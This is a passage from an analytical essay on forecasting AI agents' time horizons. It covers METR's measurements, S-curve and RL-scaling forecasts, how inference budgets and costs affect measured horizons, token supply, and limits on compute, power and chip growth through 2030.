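Here d is the release date, b is the base ability and r is the reasoning ability, which counts only for models trained to reason. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the size of each contribution. In their preferred version, b and r are both S-curves. Each rises almost exponentially, reaches an inflection point at half its maximum, and then flattens.

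They fitted this to the 15 frontier models in METR's data up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The fit put the base curve's inflection point at November 21, 2024, soon after the first reasoning models appeared, and the reasoning curve's at June 6, 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless a new breakthrough adds a third component.

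Under the model, reasoning ability can at most double after its inflection point, and base ability would by then have little left to gain. The frontier horizon should therefore end up at little more than twice its June 2026 level.

Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves first grows exponentially and eventually levels off. The growth of the product's logarithm never speeds up, because each component's logarithmic growth can only slow down. The fitted model can reproduce the acceleration in 2024 only because it switches reasoning on for some AI models and not for others. It can't predict when companies will find the next such component, and it doesn't depend on compute.

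The evidence for the S-curves is weak. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 20% error on a 160-minute horizon counts far more than a 100% error on GPT-4's five-minute horizon, so the fit depends mostly on the last few models. It also has more parameters than METR's line, and Ge and colleagues had no later data to test it on. They acknowledged these problems and presented the S-curves as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

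They also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons, with an inflection point on June 6, 2025. Frontier horizons were then about 110 minutes, so this curve implies a maximum of less than four hours. METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and raising the maximum by the same percentage gives less than six hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, well above both figures.

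### The forecasts and the measurements

Forecasters who expected rapid RL scaling to end mostly predicted a return to roughly the old pace. A rough calculation shows why. After two years at the fast pace, horizons were about ten times as long as the old trend predicted. If the millionfold increase in RL compute that Ord describes produced that whole gain, each tenfold increase in RL compute lengthened horizons about 1.5-fold. If RL compute then grew fourfold a year, it would add only 26% a year to horizons on top of the old trend, and they would grow about 4.2-fold a year instead of tenfold.

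Even after such a boost ended, horizons would remain ten times as long as on the old trend, so every later milestone would arrive about two years earlier. But forecasters who extended the fast pace would expect milestones much too soon.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt noted that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. He thought the data were consistent with a single jump at o3, followed by growth close to the historical rate. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, and mentioned diminishing returns to RL on a fixed pretrained model as a reason progress might be slower. In another forecast, from early 2026, progress begins to slow that year and returns to seven-month doublings in 2027.

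METR's measurements through November 2026 show no such slowdown at the 50% level. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, well below both forecasts. METR's revised figures put GPT-5's horizon at about 3.5 hours in August 2025. From there, doubling every seven months would have brought the frontier to at most 16 hours by November 20, 2026, and doubling every 170 days to at most 24 hours. The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra imply a doubling time of at most 4.4 months.

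Cotra had made a similar comparison early in the year. At the 2019 to 2025 growth rate, time horizons would rise from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She soon concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

These comparisons are stronger evidence against a full return to the old pace than against Greenblatt's forecast. The 40-hour figure is only 1.7 times what he forecast, which is within METR's usual error bars. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also notes that METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. A single rounded figure from the newer tasks can't show whether growth slowed in the second half of 2026 as the two-component model predicted.

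### Explanations still open to those who predicted a slowdown

The slowdown may be late. If RL took up 20% of training compute at the leading companies in late 2025 and then grew tenfold a year, it would not use the whole training budget until the second half of 2027, so the forecast of a slowdown in 2027 remains untested. But for this explanation to hold, RL compute must have grown more slowly than it did between o1 and o3 and still kept time horizons growing as fast as before.

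The boost from RL may also have faded and been replaced by something else. METR attributes most of Anthropic's continuing acceleration to AI systems that help with research. If that help sped up progress around when growth in RL compute slowed, the frontier trend could have stayed at roughly the same pace. Better training tasks could have had the same effect. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which makes a large hidden slowdown less likely. This explanation is also too easy to invoke after a failed forecast. Testing it would require figures for RL compute and for the gains from AI help with research, which outsiders don't have.

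The gains may also be concentrated in tasks that RL can train for. Newsroom America reports, for example, that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on such work could have slowed without affecting METR's main trend. Larger inference budgets could also have lengthened the measured horizons.

The most specific argument for a slowdown is based on the 80% horizon. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026 at 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 14, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5. Some of the difference comes from METR's newer tasks, which also give ratios of about 6.5 for GPT-4 and 8 for Claude 3 Opus, both older than GPT-5. Even so, the 50% horizon seems to have grown faster than the 80% horizon recently, after years of growing at nearly the same rate. Some readers of METR's charts concluded that the 80% horizon had returned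 to its earlier growth rate after o3.

The later evidence is inconsistent. One analysis of METR's data found that the 80% horizon had also doubled about every three months since 2024, but that period includes the rapid gains before o3. Naam converted benchmark scores into a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That would mean a doubling every six weeks since February, so his conversion probably overstates the horizon.

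If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same ratio of 50% horizon to 80% horizon as Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is about 2.9 hours. The 80% horizon would have doubled only every six and a half months since February, close to the pace before 2024. If the ratio is five, the 80% horizon would be eight hours and its doubling time just over three months.

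## How measured horizons depend on inference budgets

Testers can lengthen a model's time horizon without changing the model, by letting it spend more on each attempt. A horizon therefore depends on both the model M and the inference budget x. Written as h(M, x), it is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time if every attempt stops once it has cost x. It rises when a better model works with the same budget, and also when the same model gets a larger one. Over time, the two effects add up:

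growth of h = growth at a fixed budget + η × growth of x

Here η is the budget elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon rises when the budget grows by 1% and the model stays the same. If η is 0.5, doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by 41%. If η is close to zero, spending per attempt has little effect on the trend. If η is large and budgets have been growing, part of the trend depends on money and chips, whose supply may not keep growing.

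### The limits METR sets

METR tries to measure the best a model can do, regardless of cost. Kwa and colleagues gave agents enough tokens for their success rate to level off. METR now runs each model six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and staff check afterward whether the token limit was high enough. In a July note on ways to measure agents, METR (2026) pointed out that a score at the plateau is not well defined if performance never levels off.

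It can also be hard to tell whether performance has leveled off. Some models submit an answer only when the budget has almost run out, so their measured success stays flat and then jumps at the end. METR published a chart of GPT-5's performance against cost partly to show that it may have stopped the model too early.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has limited each attempt at a cybersecurity task to 2.5 million tokens, because without a cap the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap lets AISI compare models on equal terms, but the resulting horizons understate what the models can do.

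### How much a larger budget adds

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured 80% horizons on cyber tasks under different token caps. When the cap rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. These gains imply budget elasticities of 0.60 and 0.65. The 14-hour figure is shaky because AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

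The token cap affected the trend in measured horizons as well as their level. With the 2.5-million-token cap, AISI had estimated that frontier cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released in the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the 50-million-token cap than with the smaller one. If the 4.7-month doubling time also held for those models under the smaller cap, the larger cap would shorten it to 2.9 months. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed cap understates their ability by more.

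Larger inference budgets don't raise scores on every kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Scores on difficult mathematics and computer terminal tasks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

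Some of the gain came from the test conditions. In one version of the experiment, agents could submit up to 999 times and learned after each submission whether it was correct. McFadyen and colleagues found that this feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. The cyber tests gave similar feedback. A user with no automatic way to check an answer would get less from the same number of tokens.

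Longer tasks also need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Token use rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long took five to ten times as many tokens. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed AISI's simulated attack on a network, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

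With an exponent of 1 or less, an agent's token use per human hour stays level or falls as tasks get longer. But AISI also gives rough examples that imply a much steeper rise: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A 40-hour task would then use about a thousand times as many tokens as a one-hour task. The exponent is better supported because it comes from a fit to 289 tasks, though few were anywhere near a week long. If the steeper rise is right for long tasks, agents will become more expensive relative to people as their horizons grow.

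### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

Toby Ord noted in December 2025 that since GPT-2, the number of parameters in frontier models had grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Better methods and hardware had offset some of the added cost, but he thought the cost of the performance METR measures could still have grown exponentially.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. If the horizon is two hours and the agent spends $20 on such a task, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly it works. Agents remain as competitive with people as before if the hourly cost stays constant while their horizons grow, but if it rises, agents may be able to complete longer tasks long before using them for those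 tasks is worth the money.

Ord used METR's chart for GPT-5, which plots the horizon against the cost per task for several models. METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable because METR often keeps running a model well after its performance has leveled off. On the chart's logarithmic axes, every constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1. The cheapest such line that touches a model's curve gives the model's lowest hourly cost, at a point Ord calls the sweet spot. The horizon grows faster than spending until the sweet spot, after which returns diminish. He placed the start of the plateau, or saturation point, where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1% (an η of 0.1).

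The human professionals on the chart cost about $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the models' costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. The models cost far more near their longest horizons. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

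Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend comes partly from unsustainable growth in inference compute. He expected practical uses of agents to fall further behind the trend.

He also listed serious weaknesses in the data. The chart covered few models, and he had not plotted hourly cost against release date. The correlation depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5, whose costs METR had estimated from the prices of o1, an expensive older model, so their true costs could be several times lower.

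### What successful runs cost

A critic of Ord's analysis used METR's records of individual runs to calculate what each run cost, multiplying its tokens by the model's price, and compared the result with the human cost of the same task. For successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, the typical cost was about 3% of the human cost, and that percentage had not risen as horizons grew.

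The two results differ mainly because Ord's method uses the maximum an agent may spend on any task, while the critic counted what agents actually spent. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 when it succeeded on a task of one to two hours, but on the chart it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. METR's fitted curve includes successes on tasks longer than the horizon, so the cap has to be high enough to allow them. Dividing that cap by the shorter horizon overstates the hourly cost. By the critic's calculation, it does so by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model, which makes a trend very hard to detect.

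The critic also recalculated the horizons, counting a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of what human labor would cost. For models since 2024, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was 1/4 of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or there was no limit. The tighter limits excluded some models, but enough recent ones remained that the doubling time barely changed.

The 3% figure is probably too low for most buyers. Agents may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them, and buyers also pay for failures. The expected cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the probability of success, so at the 50% horizon it is twice the cost of an attempt. Retrying doesn't help with tasks a model always fails, and GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Including failures raised the figures for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly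 changed most of the others.

The critic has better evidence on whether hourly costs are rising or falling, because it covers more models, includes more recent ones and uses actual spending. But it covers only tasks with clear answers, and few that would take a person several days.

Agents do less well relative to people on open-ended work, where more effort keeps improving the result. For this work, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same amount to spend. METR recommends counting every cost, including the compute for any experiments the agent runs. It tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and The Decoder described the early results as underwhelming.

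### A horizon at a fixed share of human cost

Ord's GPT-5 figures can show how a trend at constant cost-effectiveness would differ from the headline trend. GPT-5 has a horizon of 45 minutes at $13 an hour, which is 11% of what a person costs, and two hours at $120 an hour, which is the same as a person costs. The budget per task rises about 25-fold between these points, from about $10 to $240, while the horizon rises 2.7-fold, which gives an η of 0.31. Because η depends only on ratios, it would not change if METR had overstated GPT-5's costs by the same factor throughout.

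The budget x equals the hourly cost c times the horizon h. Substituting c·h for x in h ∝ x^0.31 and solving for h gives:

h ∝ c^(0.31/0.69) = c^0.44

Halving the hourly cost therefore shortens the horizon by about 26%. If human wages stay constant and later models have curves of the same shape, then:

growth at a fixed cost ratio = headline growth − 0.44 × growth of hourly cost

All three are log growth rates, and the hourly cost is taken at the headline horizon. The table starts from the headline pace of tenfold a year that Kinniment and colleagues reported.

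| Yearly change in hourly cost | Yearly growth of horizon at a fixed cost ratio | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 13.6-fold | 3.2 months |
| Stays the same | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Doubles | 7.4-fold | 4.2 months |
| Triples | 6.2-fold | 4.6 months |
| Rises tenfold | 3.6-fold | 6.5 months |

Hourly costs would have to rise nearly 14-fold a year to halve the growth rate. So even if Ord is right that hourly costs are rising, a moderate rise would slow the affordable trend only a little. The formula fails for buyers with very tight budgets. On Ord's chart, o3 never costs less than $40 an hour, so someone willing to pay only $13 could not use it.

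If an agent's cost stays a constant fraction of a person's, spending per attempt still rises in proportion to task length. At 3% of a $120 hourly wage, an attempt costs about $7 on a two-hour task and $144 on a 40-hour task. If horizons grow tenfold a year and hourly costs stay the same, the budget per attempt also has to grow tenfold a year. With a fixed budget per attempt and an η of 0.31, the doubling time would be 5.2 months instead of 3.6. With the elasticity of 0.65 from AISI's frontier cyber result, it would be about ten months. At the start of Ord's plateau, where η is 0.1, it would be four months, but an agent with a fixed budget would soon leave the plateau as its tasks got longer. METR's trend therefore depends on growing inference budgets even if agents don't become more expensive relative to people.

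### Falling prices

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an agent that costs three times as much as a person when it is released would match the human cost after about five months, and one that costs ten times as much would match it after about 11. If every new frontier agent started at the same multiple, the time-horizon trend for agents that cost no more than a person would run parallel to METR's, a few months behind. The delay would grow only if the starting multiple kept rising. If the multiple doubled every year, the delay would grow by about three months a year.

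These calculations assume that prices for long agent tasks fall as fast as prices for benchmark questions, which is uncertain. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues which found that the cost of a fixed capability falls dramatically, while frontier performance requires more and more spending. Developers and users have used much of the savings for longer tasks and larger budgets.

Some buyers already seem willing to spend far more than 3% of a wage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Apple allows some software engineers up to $300 in tokens a day, nearly a third of the cost of eight hours of human work at $120 an hour. A company may even pay more than the human cost for work that an agent finishes sooner, or for a long project that is worth more than the labor it would otherwise require.

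### Whether there will be enough tokens

Prices can keep falling only if the supply of tokens keeps up with demand. In May, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce if they all served Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open model. The calculation covered Nvidia's two newest systems, the GB200 and GB300, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI modeled how long the chips spend computing and moving data, then adjusted the model to match 111 test runs.

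The number of output tokens the chips can produce depends mostly on how much text the model reads for each request. They could produce 20 billion per second with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million with 128,000, which is plausible for an agent deep into a long task. Epoch AI projects that this capacity will grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, as companies install more and better chips.

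Demand seems to be growing much faster. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, as has an outside estimate of the total for all providers. Epoch AI put current demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. It based that range on the AI use per employee that companies such as Apple and Meta allow or record, extrapolated to all the software engineers in the world who use AI daily.

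If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold each year. The next table shows how long supply would stay ahead, treating both estimates as if they applied to the same date.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Time until a shortage, low demand | Time until a shortage, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 18 months |
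| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 4 to 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | Already short |

The range is wide, but a shortage would affect long agent tasks first, and time horizons describe such tasks. Chips outside the calculation would add to supply, though companies need many of the world's chips for training and experiments. The demand figures mix large and small models, and some of the tenfold growth came from falling prices and from small models that are cheap to serve. Demand for tokens from large models at a constant price may therefore have grown more slowly. Epoch AI considers its estimates highly uncertain but concludes that a shortage is probably near.

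Serving users and doing research compete for the same chips. Suppose a company divides its compute roughly as OpenAI did in 2024, with five units for research and two for serving users and other purposes. If its total compute grew 3.4-fold in a year and serving needed ten times as much, serving would take 20 of its 24 units, and research would shrink from five units to fewer than four. If the company also halved the compute it needs to serve each token, research compute would grow 2.8-fold instead. The compute left for research therefore depends heavily on how efficiently companies can serve their models and how many paying customers they are willing to turn away.

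A compute shortage would raise the price of tokens from the largest models. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models, which are improving quickly, while coding and other valuable work stays on the large ones. Companies can also ration access, as Anthropic has already done by reducing usage quotas at peak hours.

If token prices doubled, METR's best-case horizons would hardly change at first, because METR needs only about 1,000 runs to test a model. The horizon an ordinary customer can afford would shrink at once. For a customer who kept spending the same share of human cost, GPT-5's curve implies a horizon about 26% shorter, and the elasticity of 0.6 from AISI's cyber tasks implies one about 65% shorter. Best-case horizons would be affected later if companies moved chips from experiments to serving paying users and so found better methods more slowly.

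## How long frontier compute can keep growing at its recent pace

If their total compute grows fast enough, companies can serve their customers without taking chips away from research. The largest training runs, the compute a single company uses and the world's stock of AI chips have grown at different rates, though forecasts often use a single rate for compute growth.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
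|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4-fold | End of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Largest single data center | 3.3-fold | August 2024 to mid-2026 |
| World's stock of AI chips | 3-fold | 2025 |
| World's stock of AI chips | 2.6-fold | Year to late 2026 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |

The number of chips used for a company's largest training runs can grow faster than the company's total only if those runs use a rising share of it. The same is true of a company's chips relative to the world's. Neither share can exceed 100%, so in the long run the growth of the world's chip stock limits the growth of both.

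### Training runs, labs and the world

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. In the first half of 2026, the largest known training run was still Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. Fivefold annual growth from that point would put the record at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether any company has trained a model that large, because there is little data on closed models after early 2025. Anthropic has stayed at the frontier even though most of its 2026 models used 10^26 FLOP or less, well below the trend.

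OpenAI is the only leading lab that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. Its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and gets 103,000 for 2023, 386,000 for 2024 and 1.74 million for 2025. Power grew about 9.5-fold in two years and computing capacity about 17-fold, so each watt delivered roughly a third more computation every year.

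OpenAI's research compute grew more slowly than its total compute in 2025. The share used for research and development fell from about five-sevenths in 2024 to around half in 2025, as serving users took up a larger share. If total compute grew fourfold, research compute grew about 2.8-fold. Frontier time horizons kept growing at their fast pace that year.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that global AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You later found, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

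Growth in the stock of chips lags growth in sales. According to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026, 2.6-fold in 2027 and 2.5-fold a year after that. This is consistent with the 2.6-fold growth over the past year reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The capacity to serve AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold, but still much less than demand for tokens, which grew roughly tenfold.

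The largest single data center is a rough guide to the largest possible training run. Epoch AI found that the record size had doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024. The estimate uses ten record-holding data points, and plausible errors in their sizes and dates give growth rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling every nine months from 2019 to 2025. Training runs grew faster than that, so developers must also have trained for longer or got more out of each chip.

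Colossus 2 has been the largest AI computing site since July 2026, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 30% of that, the site would take about six months to produce 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Lower-precision arithmetic could cut this to three months. Epoch AI expects no much larger site until the second half of 2027, when it expects a return to trend as Meta's Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids reach 3.5 to 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Even that would be about 30% below the fitted line, which passes five million in January 2028. Companies could link several sites for one training run, but so far they have done this only below frontier scale.

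### Why the leading labs can't outgrow the world for long

Josh You explains in his article that fourfold annual growth at the leading labs has to end because their compute is growing faster than the world's stock. In 2025, OpenAI's compute quadrupled and Anthropic's probably grew even faster, while the world's stock tripled. The two labs could outgrow the total because most AI chips were used for other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media, serving cloud customers or running smaller developers' models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the compute in operation. Epoch AI's September estimates for the two labs add up to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 18% of the 16 million that were probably running.

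In You's illustration, the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, their share after t years is 0.2 × (4/3)^t. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. The October sales figures suggest that threefold growth for the world is now too high. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead, the labs' share rises by a factor of 1.6 a year and reaches roughly 80% in about three years.

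| Years from the start | Share if the world grows threefold | Share if the world grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | Over 100% |

Two companies are unlikely to get every chip in the world, since other labs want them too. If their combined share stopped at half, fourfold annual growth would end around the end of 2027 on the newer figures. The five largest developers together used about 38% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so they could not all quadruple their compute every year for much longer than two years.

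However, one lab can grow by taking over another's compute. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1 from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The site has around 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The best-supplied lab could therefore sustain fourfold growth for longer than the labs as a group.

Outside forecasts put each of the two leaders at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which implies another year of roughly fourfold growth in compute. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold, their share would rise from 18% to about 28%. But OpenAI's growth may already be slowing. Its internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year and its compute about 3.4-fold.

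Spending figures also suggest a slowdown at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar usually buys about 30% more computation each year, but the price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. If those two changes canceled out, compute has recently grown about as fast as spending.

Once the leading labs can't increase their share of the world's compute, their own compute grows only as fast as the world's. A fall from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth cuts the log growth rate by a third. To avoid that slowdown, the world would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centers every year, which You thinks would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

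You doesn't expect progress to stop at that point. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips, newer chips would be better, and researchers could still train new models on the compute they had. If spending levels off after 2027, a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, and no one retires old chips, the stock of compute grows 1.8-fold in 2028, 1.6-fold in 2029 and 1.5-fold in 2030.

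### Longer lead times

Compute growth could slow even while investors remain willing to pay. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that returns on AI are too uncertain for anyone to build a thousand times more compute at once. Investors instead pay for a larger system, see what it earns, and decide on the next one. Each round takes longer than the last because larger systems need things that take longer to build.

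| What a lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

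Edelman and Ho concluded that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a lab would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

The delay is so long because each round takes longer than the one before. Suppose a 2.2-fold increase takes a year at first. On a logarithmic scale, 2.2-fold is about a third of the way to tenfold, so each round adds four months to the length of the next. The first five rounds last 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 months, and going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over nine years instead of a little over five. If the effect were half as strong, which Edelman and Ho considered plausible, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around late 2032.

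Data center construction has gone faster than Edelman and Ho's argument implies. Epoch AI (2025) later found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. Edelman and Ho had cited Hyperion as a project that would take until late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects it will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. OpenAI's compute spending has also grown more than 2.2-fold a year. Investors seem willing to fund the next round of spending before they know the results of the last one.

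Chip factories have the longest lead times in the table, and nothing since 2025 shows that companies can shorten them much. The argument from lead times is therefore a better reason to expect slower growth in the world's chip supply around 2030 than to expect a slowdown at any one lab. It is also of little use for predicting the size of training runs in the near term, because Edelman and Ho expected labs to keep expanding those fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of their chips.

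### The case for growth until 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that no physical constraint has to stop the scaling trend before 2030. It projects that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year, so the largest models of 2030 would use a thousand times as much as the largest of 2025. An earlier Epoch AI study, by Sevilla and colleagues in 2024, examined power, chip manufacturing, data and delays in moving information between chips. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

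*AI in 2030* projects that the world's installed compute capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year. Training runs can grow faster because a frontier run in 2025 used only 2.5% of that capacity. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a single run would take about five and a half years to reach all installed capacity, so the trend could continue until about the end of the decade.

A single lab would run out of compute earlier. For a lab with a tenth of the world's compute, such a run already takes a quarter of its chips. If the lab's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year while its largest run grows 4.5-fold, that run would need all of the lab's chips in less than two and a half years, leaving none for experiments or customers.

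### Power

*AI in 2030* projected that the power demand of frontier AI would grow about 2.1-fold a year. So far, companies have kept up with that pace at their largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the highest power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year.

The outlook for electricity supply as a whole is less encouraging. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in its November 2026 World Energy Outlook that data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that power generation and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centers. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*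 (2026), planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and companies won't build all of them. The property firm JLL forecasts that global data center capacity will rise from 103 gigawatts to 200 by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026).

These projections include too little power for compute to keep growing at the pace current chip sales imply. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing capacity, the AI chips running at the end of 2025 needed about 17 gigawatts. If each watt keeps delivering a third more computation every year, 2.5-fold annual growth in compute requires 1.9-fold annual growth in power. Even if AI got all of the 97 gigawatts in JLL's forecast, that power would sustain this growth only until about the end of 2028. Averaged over 2025 to 2030, JLL's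 forecast allows compute to grow about twofold a year. The IEA's projection, equivalent to about 43 gigawatts of extra average demand from AI, allows about 1.7-fold. Compute already grew 2.6-fold in 2026, so growth in later years would have to be slower than these averages.

The IEA's projection may well be too low. It is based on governments' stated policies and, if the growth is spread evenly across years, adds fewer than nine gigawatts of AI demand a year worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course to add nearly eight in 2026, though some of that came from sites that had served other companies. Power probably won't stop the world's compute from growing 2.5-fold in 2027, but it makes growth at that rate doubtful in the early 2030s. Spreading training over several sites, as *AI in 2030* expects companies to do, avoids the limits of a local grid but doesn't reduce the total power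 needed.

### Chip packaging, memory and data

The IEA also lists shortages of chip packaging and memory among the limits on growth. Packaging joins a processor to the stacks of fast memory it needs, so a shortage of packaging capacity can delay finished chips even when factories can make enough processors. Sevilla and colleagues had already identified packaging and memory as the main near-term limits on chip production.

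Manufacturers can still increase output quickly from one quarter to the next. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, rose by about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to roughly 800,000. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are also more powerful. These figures cover one supplier in one quarter, and Broadcom may have got packaging and memory that other chipmakers wanted.

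Sustaining this pace until 2030 would be much harder. For sales of computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers would have to sell nearly 100 times as much in 2030 as in 2025. Better chips will supply part of that increase, but the rest has to come from more factory capacity. A new factory takes four to five years to build, so work on the factories that will make chips in 2031 has to start about now.

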